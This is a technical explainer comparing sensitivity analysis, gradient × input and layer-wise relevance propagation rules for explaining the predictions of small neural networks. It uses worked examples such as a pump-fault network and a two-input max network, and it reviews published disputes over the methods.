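# Decomposition-based and sensitivity-based attribution for small neural networks

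## What attribution scores are and what counts as a small network

Attribution methods give each input of a neural network a score for its part in one prediction. A network that rates the risk of a pump failing from its temperature and vibration returns only a number. Attribution scores can show which reading the number depends on or which reading it came from, and these are different questions. Sensitivity analysis addresses the first by scoring each input by how steeply the output changes with it. Decomposition methods, of which layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is the best known, address the second by dividing the output into shares, one per input. Class activation maps do something similar for regions of an image. Much of the published work on these methods concerns large image classifiers. Many networks in daily use are far smaller, and it is less obvious which scores are worth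 computing for them.

### A network with two inputs

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. Training sets the weights and biases. According to the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, the most popular activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Without a nonlinear activation function between layers, the whole network would be equivalent to a single linear formula.

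Suppose the pump's scaled temperature is 3 and its scaled vibration is 1. Hidden unit A has weights 1 and 2 and a bias of −1, so its sum is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Hidden unit B has weights −1 and 1 and no bias, so its sum is −2, which ReLU turns into 0. The output unit for the class "fault" computes 2·A − 3·B = 8, which is the logit, or raw score, for that class. If the logit for "no fault" is 6, the usual conversion (softmax) gives probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. Explaining the "fault" logit instead of the probability leaves out the effect of the other class, since the probability of a fault can rise merely because the "no fault" logit fell.

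With B at zero, the network reduces to 2·temperature + 4·vibration − 2. Every ReLU network follows a linear formula like this around a given input, until some unit switches on or off. Here B switches on once vibration passes 3, after which each further unit of vibration adds 1 to the logit instead of 4.

Both layers of this network are dense, so every unit receives every output of the layer before. In a convolutional layer, each unit receives only a small patch of the input. The layer applies the same set of weights, called a filter, to every patch, producing a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. Stanford's *Convolutional Neural Networks* gives a typical sequence of layers for small colour images, in which twelve filters produce twelve 32 × 32 maps, a pooling layer shrinks each map to 16 × 16 by summarising neighbouring values, and a dense layer turns the result into ten class scores.

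### What "small" means

In this report, a small network has one to about six layers of trained weights, dense or convolutional. ReLU and pooling have no weights and do not count, so the pump network has two layers. This limits only depth, so a small network can still be wide. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, trained a network to estimate the global mean temperature from a map of 10,512 grid cells. It had hidden layers of eight and five units and one output, which makes three layers and roughly 84,000 weights, nearly all in the first layer.

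Small networks also suit tables of measurements. In *Comparing Explanations between Random Forests and Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), Harris and Grzes used networks with a single hidden layer on datasets about glaucoma patients, wines, abalone and phishing websites, each with 8 to 66 features. Networks of this size also suit short sensor signals, small images such as handwritten digits, and physical systems with few variables. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), Higgs, Jones and colleagues trained a dense network with three hidden layers to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that meteorologists use as a standard example of chaos.

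The exact cut-off is a convention, but there is a reason to base it on depth. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) compared several contribution methods across networks of different sizes. All of them gave equivalent results on a very shallow network that classified film reviews, because the network behaved almost linearly. On Inception V3, an image classifier with dozens of layers, the gradient-based methods were poor even at predicting whether a pixel counted for or against the class.

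### One prediction or the whole dataset

The user first chooses one of the network's outputs. For an input with $N$ features, an attribution method then returns $N$ scores, one for each feature. A positive score usually means that the feature raised the output, and a negative score that the feature lowered it, though some methods drop the sign. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations* (2024), a study of networks trained on tabular data, used the output with the largest value, which is the class the network predicts. The Lorenz network has three inputs and three outputs, so explaining every output gives nine scores per forecast.

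Attribution scores explain a single prediction and do not rank features by their general importance. The wine data came with a professional opinion that two of the features strongly influence every class of wine, but the rating of one particular bottle may depend on something else. Harris and Grzes distinguish between these two kinds of importance. To get a dataset-wide ranking, they ranked the features in the explanation of each of 100 cases and averaged the ranks.

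Such averaging can lose information. If a feature raises half the predictions and lowers the other half, its signed scores can cancel to zero. Taking absolute values first prevents this but discards the direction of the effect. Higgs and colleagues had a related problem when they summed absolute scores over the three outputs of their network. One input variable ranked as the most important, but the total didn't show that it acted mainly through a single output.

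The terms "local" and "global" are easy to misread because papers define them differently. Most authors use "local" for the explanation of one prediction and "global" for a description of the model over a dataset. Ancona and colleagues use "local" for derivatives and "global" for contributions, both of which concern a single prediction.

### What would change the output, and what made it up

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, put the division in terms of a network that detects cars. Sensitivity analysis addresses "what makes this image more/less a car?", while decomposition addresses "what makes this image a car?". The arithmetic differs accordingly. Sensitivity scores in their formulation are squared derivatives, and they add up to the squared length of the gradient:

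$$\sum_i \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 = \lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert^2$$

Decomposition scores add up, exactly or nearly, to the output $f(x)$.

For the pump, the derivatives are 2 for temperature and 4 for vibration. Squaring them gives sensitivity scores of 4 and 16, so vibration ranks higher. These scores add up to 20, which has no particular relation to the logit of 8. Multiplying each derivative by the reading instead gives contributions of 6 for temperature and 4 for vibration, so temperature ranks higher, and the bias accounts for the remaining −2 of the logit.

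Ancona and colleagues have an example that needs no network at all. A person's capital in ten years depends on two investments:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so a spare dollar should go into the second investment. Now suppose the person has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. The capital comes to 115,000 dollars, of which the first investment supplied 105,000 and the second 10,000. (The paper mistakenly prints the last figure as 1,000, but its own total requires 10,000.) The second investment ranks higher by derivative, and the first ranks higher by contribution. Both rankings are right, because the derivative measures how much another dollar would add, while the contribution measures how much of the capital came from each investment.

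Ancona and colleagues add that the two tasks converge when the model is linear. This claim needs qualifying, because their example is linear and the rankings are still opposite. Linearity makes the derivative the same everywhere, so multiplying it by the amount invested gives the exact contribution.

The example also shows that derivatives depend on the units of the inputs. This weakness matters a good deal for tables, where one column may be in years and the next in milligrams. If the first investment is counted in units of 100,000 dollars and the second in units of 1,000, the derivatives become 105,000 and 10,000, and their ranking flips, but the contributions don't change. Comparisons of derivatives across columns therefore depend on how someone scaled the data.

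The two kinds of score can differ sharply in a trained network. The Lorenz system circles within one of two lobes and occasionally crosses to the other. Near the crossing region, where two of the variables are close to zero, a small change to either can determine which lobe comes next, and Higgs and colleagues found the derivatives largest there. Derivative times input gave these two variables small scores there because their values were near zero. Over 500 sampled states, the signed scores of the two families were close to uncorrelated (between −0.08 and 0.02). With signs removed, the correlation rose as high as 0.35, so much of the difference is in the signs.

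Squaring a derivative discards its direction. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) measured a similar loss for methods that alter an input and record how much the prediction moves. In an audit of 72 image models, it compared cases in which the responses were nearly the same size but the models behaved differently. A three-way breakdown of the response (supporting the final effect, opposing it, or fading by the end) matched the observed behaviour in 96.4% of cases. Size alone matched it in 35.0%, about the same as guessing among three options.

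### The baseline

An account of where the money came from seems to have only one answer, and it does not. Saying that the first investment supplied 105,000 dollars compares the actual situation with one in which the person invested nothing. That reference point is the baseline. For a linear model, Mamalakis and colleagues write the contribution of each input as

$$w_i\,(x_i - \hat{x}_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight and $\hat{x}_i$ the baseline value. Take as the baseline a typical customer who put 98,000 dollars into the first investment and 500 into the second. The contributions become 1.05 × 2,000 = 2,100 and 10 × 500 = 5,000, and now the second investment leads. The scores add up to 7,100, the amount by which this person will be ahead of the typical customer. Nothing about the model or the person has changed.

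For the map of 2022, the climate network gave a global mean of 15.4 °C. Mamalakis and colleagues explained this output relative to four baselines, using two methods that let the user set the baseline (integrated gradients and Deep SHAP). Here too, the attribution maps changed from one baseline to the next, although the two methods agreed almost perfectly at each one.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Scores must add up to | Where the scores concentrated |
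|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0 °C | 15.4 °C | Broad band from 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Mean of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, north Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | North Pacific and Southern Ocean, weakly |
| Mean of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Most of the globe, led by the Himalayas and eastern Asia |

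A reader of the first map would conclude that the Himalayas hardly matter. They are among the strongest contributors on the second.

Relevance propagation has an implicit baseline, which plain derivatives do not need. Mamalakis and colleagues treat this baseline as zero, and Higgs and colleagues add that it applies unit by unit and depends on the sharing rule. Under the basic rule, as under derivative times input, an input of zero always scores zero. If a column codes smokers as 1 and non-smokers as 0, not smoking can never receive credit for a low predicted risk, however heavily the network relies on it. Standardising a column moves its zero to the average, so the scores then describe departures from an average case. This is often a sensible comparison, but it is a choice made during data preparation.

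*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) ties the choice of baseline to what it means for a feature to be missing. A black pixel can represent a missing one if the background is black, but a blood pressure of zero can't represent a missing reading. Mamalakis and colleagues consider the choice somewhat easier for classification, because the classes already provide a comparison and one baseline with no information about any class should be enough.

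### The dispute over small networks

Montavon and colleagues think layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gives the user of a small network information that derivatives do not, because sensitivity scores explain a variation in the output, not the output itself. Measurements on large networks also favored LRP. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) reported that sensitivity heatmaps of photographs were much noisier than LRP heatmaps, and that LRP also did better when the researchers disturbed the highest-scoring regions and recorded the drop in the class score.

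Harris and Grzes found nearly the reverse. In simulated tables where one feature alone decided the class, sensitivity analysis identified that feature almost perfectly, while LRP consistently did poorly. They suspect that LRP suits deep networks and raw inputs such as pixels. Depth is the less convincing part of that explanation, because in their own test on a handwritten zero, the network had a single hidden layer of 40 units, yet LRP traced the digit clearly and sensitivity analysis produced a scatter of points. They also used only the positive-only rule, which ignores negative weights, so their result does not count against every form of LRP.

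Ancona and colleagues proved that when all the activation functions are ReLUs and the small stabilizing term is negligible, the basic rule of LRP gives exactly the derivative times the input. For the pump, it gives the same 6 and 4 as the multiplication did. The two remaining questions for small ReLU networks are whether contributions serve a user better than derivatives do, and whether any of LRP's other rules yields better contributions than the multiplication.

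Proofs can establish when methods must agree, but not whether their scores are useful. Experiments with a known right answer come closer to showing this, provided the answer and the scores measure the same quantity. Higgs and colleagues used the Lorenz equations to derive one reference for derivatives and another for contributions. Excluding the positive-only rule, the sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference and at only 0.19 to 0.33 with the mismatched one. A sound method can appear to fail when researchers compare it with the wrong reference, and simulated tables whose "right answer" is a list of weights are open to that objection.

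Deletion tests don't require knowing the correct scores. The experimenter removes inputs in order of their scores and records how the output falls. But removing an input means replacing it with another value, usually zero, so the test has its own baseline. When inputs are correlated, the test also gives the network combinations that never occur in practice. Weight-scrambling tests replace trained weights with random ones, on the reasoning that scores that stay the same cannot reflect what the network learned.

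Scientists and doctors have also reported on using the scores for real problems. These reports are the closest to what a user cares about but the hardest to weigh. Ancona and colleagues warn that people judge an explanation more favourably when it matches their expectations, which penalises a method that correctly exposes a network's odd behaviour.

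## How sensitivity analysis and relevance propagation compute their scores

To compute either kind of score, a program runs the input forward through the trained network and then works backward from one output to the inputs. For sensitivity analysis it carries derivatives backward, and for relevance propagation it carries shares of the output. Montavon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network small enough to check by hand, which returns the larger of two non-negative numbers:

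$$f(x)=\max(0,\;0.5\,h_1+0.5\,h_2+0.5\,h_3)$$

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_2-x_1),\qquad h_3=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2)$$

The network has two layers of weights and no biases. The larger of two numbers equals half their sum plus half the difference between them. In this network, $h_3$ is the sum, and either $h_1$ or $h_2$ is the difference. For the input (3, 1), the hidden units have the values 2, 0 and 4, and the output is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3.

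### Derivatives and gradient × input

Sensitivity scores are squared derivatives:

$$S_i=\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

At (3, 1), $h_2$ is off. A small increase in $x_1$ raises $h_1$ and $h_3$ by the amount of the increase, and each adds half of that to the output, so the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 1. An increase in $x_2$ lowers $h_1$ and raises $h_3$ equally, so the effects cancel and the derivative is 0. The scores are therefore (1, 0). They add up to 1, the squared length of the gradient, while the output is 3. At (300, 100) the output is 300, but the scores are still (1, 0) because the same hidden units are on.

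Published definitions vary. Higgs and colleagues keep the sign of the derivative. Harris and Grzes combine the derivatives of all the network's outputs $o_k$:

$$S_i=\sqrt{\sum_k\left(\frac{\partial o_k}{\partial x_i}\right)^2}$$

With a single output, the sensitivity score is the absolute value of the derivative, which ranks the inputs in the same order as the squared derivative. With several classes, the score combines an input's effect on all of them, so it cannot show which class the input matters for.

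Gradient × input multiplies the signed derivative by the input's value:

$$R_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

At (3, 1) it gives (3, 0), which adds up to the output. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, derive the method from a Taylor approximation, which estimates a function's value at one point from its value and slope at another. They compare the input with an all-zeros input and ignore both the output at zero and the approximation error. Montavon and colleagues show that both are zero for a ReLU network without biases, because halving all the inputs halves the output and the same units stay on as the inputs shrink towards zero. Biases break this proportionality, which is why the sum of the pump's contributions differed from its logit by 2.

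### Relevance propagation and the basic rule

Relevance propagation reaches the inputs one layer at a time. The output unit starts with a relevance equal to its own value, here 3. Each unit $k$ then divides its relevance $R_k$ among the units $j$ that feed it, and each of those adds up what it receives:

$$\sum_j R_{j\leftarrow k}=R_k,\qquad R_j=\sum_k R_{j\leftarrow k}$$

Montavon and colleagues compare relevance propagation to electric current, which splits at a junction without any of it disappearing. If every unit passes on all its relevance, the input scores must add up to the network's output. This property, called conservation, fixes only the total, and the sharing rule determines how much each input gets.

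The basic rule shares relevance in proportion to signed contributions. A unit with value $a_j$ and weight $w_{jk}$ contributes $a_jw_{jk}$ to unit $k$, whose bias is $b_k$:

$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_jw_{jk}}{z_k}\,R_k,\qquad z_k=b_k+\sum_j a_jw_{jk}$$

At (3, 1), the three hidden units contribute 1, 0 and 2 to the output, so those are their relevances. The weighted inputs to $h_1$ sum to 3 − 1 = 2, so it passes 3/2 of its relevance to $x_1$ and −1/2 to $x_2$, or 1.5 and −0.5. The weighted inputs to $h_3$ sum to 3 + 1 = 4, so it passes 1.5 to $x_1$ and 0.5 to $x_2$. In total, $x_1$ receives 3 and $x_2$ receives 0, the same scores as with gradient × input. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) describes how relevance passes through activation functions unchanged, so they need no separate rule.

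The intermediate numbers are useful because they show effects that cancel in the final scores. The score of 0 for $x_2$ is the sum of −0.5 through $h_1$ and +0.5 through $h_3$. Montavon and colleagues call isolating one such path "filtering" and list it as something relevance propagation allows and sensitivity analysis does not. In a network with only a few hidden units, a user can inspect every path.

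If $z_k$ is zero, the division fails. The usual remedy is to add a small stabilizer ε to the denominator, with the same sign as $z_k$. The stabilizer removes some relevance, and *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation* (2026) gives the exact amount lost at each layer:

$$\sum_k\frac{\varepsilon}{|z_k|+\varepsilon}\,R_k$$

A unit whose sum is no larger than ε loses at least half its relevance, while a unit with a large sum loses almost none. Higgs and colleagues used ε = 0.1, which they consider relatively large. In the max network at (3, 1), that value gives scores of about (2.80, 0.01), so 0.19 of the output is lost. The stabilizer's sign also matters. Some published formulas, including theirs, always add a positive number, so if an output unit's sum is −0.1, adding 0.1 causes the division by zero that the stabilizer should prevent.

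### Rules that separate positive from negative contributions

The αβ rule shares relevance separately among the contributions that raised a unit and those that lowered it. With $(\cdot)^+$ for the positive part of a number and $(\cdot)^-$ for the negative part, it is

$$R_j=\sum_k\left(\alpha\,\frac{(a_jw_{jk})^+}{\sum_j(a_jw_{jk})^+}-\beta\,\frac{(a_jw_{jk})^-}{\sum_j(a_jw_{jk})^-}\right)R_k,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1$$

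A common choice is α = 2 and β = 1. Unit $h_1$ has a relevance of 1, so $x_1$ receives 2 and $x_2$ receives −1. The shares still add to 1, but both are larger than under the basic rule.

Conservation depends on each unit having contributions of both signs. The output unit and $h_3$ have only positive contributions. If a program treats the empty negative term as zero, each of these units passes on twice its relevance, and the final scores are (10, 0) for an output of 3. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 for such units avoids this and gives (3.5, −0.5).

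With α = 1 and β = 0 everywhere, only the contributions that raised a unit count. When the inputs to a layer are non-negative, this gives the positive-only rule in its usual form:

$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_jw_{jk}^+}{\sum_j a_jw_{jk}^+}\,R_k$$

Unit $h_1$ now gives its whole relevance of 1 to $x_1$, since $x_2$ only lowered it. Unit $h_3$ gives 1.5 to $x_1$ and 0.5 to $x_2$ as before, so the total is (2.5, 0.5). No score can be negative unless the output is. Higgs and colleagues object that this discards the difference between supporting and opposing evidence, which often has a physical meaning when a network predicts a quantity.

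The γ rule replaces each weight $w$ with $w+\gamma w^+$ and then shares relevance as the basic rule does. This gives positive weights more influence without ignoring negative ones. The scores match the basic rule's when γ = 0 and approach the positive-only rule's as γ grows. With γ = 1 in the first layer, they are (2.7, 0.3).

Montavon and colleagues implement the positive-only rule in four steps per layer. For the first layer of the max network, where the hidden relevances are 1, 0 and 2, the steps are:

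1. *Forward.* Run the inputs through a copy of the layer with its negative weights and biases set to zero. For (3, 1) this gives 3, 1 and 4.
2. *Divide.* Divide each hidden unit's relevance by the result: 1/3, 0 and 1/2.
3. *Backward.* Send these ratios back through the same positive weights. Input $x_1$ receives 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6, and $x_2$ receives 1/2.
4. *Multiply.* Multiply by the inputs: 3 × 5/6 = 2.5 and 1 × 1/2 = 0.5.

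The same code works for convolutional layers, because deep learning libraries supply their forward and backward operations. It computes the basic rule if the original weights replace the positive ones. The ratios are then 1/2, 0 and 1/2. The backward step gives the derivatives, 1 and 0, so multiplying by the inputs gives gradient × input here.

### The first layer, biases and pooling

The positive-only rule assumes that a layer's inputs are not negative. ReLU guarantees this for hidden layers, but a standardised column in a table is negative for every case below the average. The rule's two formulas agree in the hidden layers but can disagree when a table has negative entries. For example, a standardised temperature of −2 with a weight of −1 raises a unit by 2. The formula that keeps positive *weights* ignores this contribution, while the one that keeps positive *products* counts it. Harris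 and Grzes avoided the problem by scaling every feature to between 0 and 1.

Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, recommend separate rules for the first layer. For $N$ inputs that can take any real value, the $w^2$ rule shares relevance by squared weights:

$$R_i=\sum_j R_j\,\frac{w_{ij}^2}{w_{1j}^2+\dots+w_{Nj}^2}$$

For pixels with a known lower bound $l_i$ and upper bound $u_i$, the $z^B$ rule is

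$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_iw_{ij}-l_iw_{ij}^+-u_iw_{ij}^-}{\sum_i\left(x_iw_{ij}-l_iw_{ij}^+-u_iw_{ij}^-\right)}\,R_j$$

On the max network, the $w^2$ rule gives (1.5, 1.5) at both (3, 1) and (1, 3). All the first-layer weights are 1 or −1, so the rule splits relevance equally between the inputs and loses the information about which was larger. In a deep network, the upper layers might already have assigned relevance to the right region before this last step, but a two-layer network has only one layer above the first. The $z^B$ rule, with bounds of 0 and 4, gives (2, 1) at (3, 1). Here $x_2$ gets credit for being 3 below its maximum, since a low $x_2$ raises $h_1$. That is reasonable for a dark pixel that helps to form a shape, but the score depends on the chosen upper bound.

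Biases are also part of a unit's sum, and there are two common ways to treat them. Koenen and Wright include the bias in the denominator, so it absorbs some relevance. Hidden unit A of the pump network has contributions of 3 from temperature and 2 from vibration and a bias of −1, which sum to 4. The unit receives the whole logit of 8, so temperature gets 6, vibration gets 4 and the bias gets −2. The alternative is to leave the bias out and divide by 5. Temperature then gets 4.8 and vibration gets 3.2, which add up to 8. This restores conservation, but the inputs' scores now include the effect of the bias, which is the same for every case, and they no longer match gradient × input.

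Another way to avoid the problem is to restrict or remove the network's biases. Montavon and colleagues advise training with biases of zero or less, and Harris and Grzes trained without biases. DeepLIFT, a related method that Koenen and Wright describe, instead explains the difference between the outputs for two inputs, so the biases cancel.

A pooling layer has no weights, but relevance must still pass through it. Average pooling acts like a layer with equal positive weights, so the ordinary rules apply. For max pooling, Samek and colleagues give all the relevance to the largest value in the pool. Montavon and colleagues prefer to share it in proportion to the values, so that relevance doesn't switch suddenly from one input to another when their values are nearly equal.

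The max network computes the same function as a max-pooling layer with two inputs. At (3, 1), winner-take-all pooling gives (3, 0), proportional sharing gives (2.25, 0.75), and the positive-only rule applied to the ReLU version gives (2.5, 0.5). In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) use "implementation invariance" to mean that networks that compute the same function always receive the same scores. Gradients have this property, but most propagation rules do not, so rebuilding a network in an equivalent form may change the explanation of the same prediction.

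### What happens when the larger input changes

Moving the input from (2.01, 1.99) to (1.99, 2.01) leaves the output at 2.01 but changes which input is the larger. The scores respond very differently:

| Method | (3, 1) | (2.01, 1.99) | (1.99, 2.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Gradient × input | (3, 0) | (2.01, 0) | (0, 2.01) |
| Basic rule | (3, 0) | (2.01, 0) | (0, 2.01) |
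| Basic rule, ε = 0.1 | (2.799, 0.011) | (1.094, 0.767) | (0.767, 1.094) |
| γ rule, γ = 1 | (2.7, 0.3) | (1.025, 0.985) | (0.985, 1.025) |
| Positive-only rule | (2.5, 0.5) | (1.015, 0.995) | (0.995, 1.015) |

Sensitivity analysis, gradient × input and the basic rule transfer the entire score from one input to the other, while the positive-only rule changes each score by 0.02. Montavon and colleagues measure continuity by the largest ratio of the change in scores to the distance between two input points. For this move, the ratio is about 142 for gradient × input and 1.4 for the positive-only rule. As the two points get closer together, the ratio for gradient × input grows without limit, but the ratio for the positive-only rule stays bounded.

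The same pattern appeared in a convolutional network that classified handwritten digits. As an image of a "2" moved from left to right, the network's output varied little, but the scores from sensitivity analysis and gradient × input changed sharply. The scores from the positive-only family of rules stayed reasonably smooth.

The derivative of the max function correctly jumps where its two inputs are equal, because the function switches there from depending on one input to depending on the other. Montavon and colleagues require explanations to be continuous, on the grounds that nearly equivalent inputs should have nearly equivalent explanations. The case for continuity is stronger for contributions, because it seems odd to credit the whole output to an input that is only 0.02 larger than the other.

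Shapley values, which Higgs and colleagues also computed for their network, can be used to check these scores. They average an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could change from a baseline to their actual values. Starting from (0, 0), raising $x_1$ to 3 adds 3 if it happens first and 2 if $x_2$ is already 1, for an average of 2.5. Raising $x_2$ to 1 adds 1 if it happens first and 0 if $x_1$ is already 3, for an average of 0.5. These averages equal the positive-only scores, as they do for every non-negative input to this network. The match isn't guaranteed in other networks, but it shows that (2.5, 0.5) is a sensible answer to a clear question. So is (3, 0), since removing $x_2$ alone would leave the output at 3.

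The table also shows a simpler way to remove the jump. With a stabilizer of 0.1, the basic rule's scores change steeply but continuously. The stabilizer prevents errors, but its size also affects the explanation whenever a unit is close to switching on or off.

### Deep Taylor decomposition and its critics

Montavon and colleagues use deep Taylor decomposition to justify counting only positive contributions, since smoothness alone does not justify this. A Taylor approximation can divide up a function's value if it starts from a root point, an input where the function is zero. For a whole network, a good root point is hard to find and the derivatives can be noisy, so deep Taylor decomposition approximates each unit separately, working down from the output.

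The derivation assumes that a unit's relevance is its value times a positive constant, $R_k=a_kc_k$. Relevance then behaves like a ReLU unit with rescaled weights, and its root points are easy to find. The positive-only rule comes from lowering the inputs with positive weights until the unit reaches zero, while keeping the inputs with negative weights fixed.

For $h_1$ at (3, 1), the constant is 0.5 and the relevance is $0.5(x_1-x_2)=1$. Lowering $x_1$ from 3 to 1 brings the relevance to zero, so the root point is (1, 1). The derivatives are 0.5 and −0.5, and the inputs differ from the root point by 2 and 0. Multiplying each derivative by the corresponding difference gives shares of 1 and 0, as the positive-only rule requires. The procedure works one layer down only if the next set of factors is also roughly constant. Montavon and colleagues argue that it is, because each factor depends on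 any one unit only through two nested sums, which dilute that unit's effect.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, dispute nearly every part of this argument. They first argue that the factors cannot be constant across all inputs, because the output can change completely. In the pump network, for example, a temperature of 3 and a vibration of 1 give hidden unit A a value of 4, B a value of 0 and a logit of 8. At a temperature of 1 and a vibration of 2, A is still 4, but B is 1 and the logit is 5. Since B has a negative weight, the positive-only rule assigns the whole logit to A both times, so A's factor drops from 2 to 1.25. The dilution argument is also weakest for narrow layers, where each sum has few terms.

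A first-order Taylor approximation is exact for a ReLU network if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input, where the same linear formula applies to both. Sixt and Landgraf prove that working layer by layer does not enlarge the region from which a valid root point can come, and the propagation rules have no mechanism for keeping root points inside it. Sixt and Landgraf tested the rules on a network with three layers of ten units, random weights and non-positive biases, using 1,000 random inputs. No rule kept all its root points in the right region. With γ = 1, only 38.7% of root points had the same gradient as the input, and 13.85% gave the same output as the input, so they could not explain the output. The network was untrained, but one counterexample is enough to show that the rules do not guarantee valid root points, and this one is a small network.

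They also reject the reason for keeping biases at or below zero, which was to make the all-zeros input a root point. A unit with a bias of −1 outputs zero there, but it is switched off, so its derivative is also zero. An approximation from that point would give every input a score of zero.

Even valid root points leave too much freedom. Any point where $x_1=x_2$ makes the relevance of $h_1$ zero, and the choice among them decides how the two inputs share it:

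| Root point for $h_1$ | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ | Matching rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.5 | −0.5 | Basic rule |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | Positive-only rule |
| (2, 2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | $w^2$ rule |
| (3, 3) | 0 | 1 | None of those above |

Each row adds up to 1, and all four points lie on the edge of the input's linear region. Sixt and Landgraf prove that if the root points stay fixed when the input moves slightly, the method reduces to the gradient times the distance from the root point, which is close to the gradient × input method it was meant to improve on. If the root points move with the input, as (1, 1) does when $x_2$ changes, the theory doesn't limit how they move. A suitable choice can then produce any explanation, so Sixt and Landgraf call the theory "clearly insufficient."

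Samek and colleagues count the theory behind relevance propagation among its strengths because it lets them design rules for particular kinds of layers. But Sixt and Landgraf's proofs mean that the theory cannot be used to show that one rule's scores are more correct than another's. The positive-only rule may still work well, but only tests of its scores can establish whether it does.

### Dividing by small sums

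The basic rule divides by the sum of the contributions to a unit, which can be tiny even when the contributions are large. Koenen and Wright warn that positive and negative contributions can cancel and so magnify the scores in the layer below. At (2.01, 1.99), the contributions to $h_1$ are 2.01 and −1.99, which sum to 0.02, so the rule multiplies the unit's relevance by 100.5 for the first input and by −99.5 for the second. The relevance is only 0.01, so the shares are 1.005 and −0.995. But they do not shrink as the unit approaches zero, and they swap when $h_2$ becomes active instead, so the scores jump.

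In a ReLU network with the bias in the denominator, a unit's relevance always shrinks along with its sum, and the scores equal gradient × input, which involves no division. If the formula leaves out the bias, the denominator can approach zero while the unit stays active, and the scores can become arbitrarily large. Suppose a unit has contributions of 2.01 and −2.00, a bias of 1 and a relevance equal to its value, 1.01. With the bias in the denominator, the inputs receive 2.01 and −2.00. Without it, the denominator is 0.01 and they receive about 203 and −202. A sigmoid unit has a similar problem because its value is 0.5 when its sum is zero.

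In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) define the basic rule without the bias in the denominator. They trained a network with dense layers of 256, 128 and 10 units on handwritten digits over uneven grey backgrounds, reaching 91% accuracy on the validation images. The pixels that the basic rule ranked highest did not trace the digits well. Nyiri and Gibaru attribute this to small denominators, which is plausible for their formula but would not apply to the version that includes the bias.

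Their remedy, Relative LRP, drops the division by the sum. In a dense layer with $n$ inputs, each input receives

$$R_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_j x_iw_{ij}R_j$$

The max network then gets scores of (4.5, 0.5) at (3, 1). Near the crossing point, at (2.01, 1.99), the scores are about (1.35, 1.33), so the jump is gone. The user also has no stabilizer or γ to set. But conservation is lost, because the scores no longer add up to the output. At (3, 1) they add up to 5 and the output is 3, and at (6, 2) they add up to 40 and the output is 6. Nyiri and Gibaru say that conservation holds up to a factor, but any scores with a non-zero sum satisfy that condition. Only the proportions within one explanation are meaningful, and here they are 90% and 10% at both points.

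Relative LRP was also tested on a network with two convolutional and two dense layers that classified digits with 98% accuracy. The test blacked out all but the highest-scoring pixels and ran the network again. With pixels ranked by the absolute value of their Relative LRP scores, the top 5% were enough to get more than 98% accuracy for every digit. But all the methods compared, including the basic rule, quickly passed 95% accuracy, so small denominators had not kept the basic rule from finding useful pixels. For a small ReLU network, putting the bias in the denominator is a simpler fix than a new rule.

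### Combining the rules and telling them apart

Each layer's calculation needs only the relevance from the layer above, so each layer can use a different rule. Samek and colleagues recommend a composite rule for image classifiers: the basic rule with a stabilizer in the dense layers near the output, the γ or positive-only rule in the convolutional layers, and a special rule for the pixels. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, they suggest starting with the positive-only rule in every hidden layer because it has no settings to adjust. If the task has an objective measure of quality, they advise trying several combinations and choosing the one that scores best.

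A small network has fewer layers in which to combine different rules. In the max network, the output unit has only positive weights, so the basic and positive-only rules agree there and the scores depend on the rule used in the first layer. For a small dense network, following the recommendation for dense layers means using the stabilized basic rule nearly everywhere, which gives scores close to gradient × input. In a network with four layers of weights, Higgs and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between gradient × input and both the stabilized basic rule and a composite with the γ rule in one layer. When they used the positive-only rule in that layer instead, the correlation fell to 0.68.

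A reader comparing such results needs to know which rule each paper used, and the names are unreliable:

| Rule | Names in use |
|---|---|
| Basic rule | LRP-0, LRP-z, z-rule, simple rule |
| Basic rule with stabilizer | LRP-ε |
| Positive-only rule | z⁺-rule, LRP-α1β0, excitation backprop; "z-rule" in Harris and Grzes |

Harris and Grzes call the positive-only rule the "z-rule", but in geoscience, Higgs and colleagues use "z-rule" and "LRP-z" for the basic rule. Readers who miss this could mistake Harris and Grzes's poor results for evidence against the basic rule.

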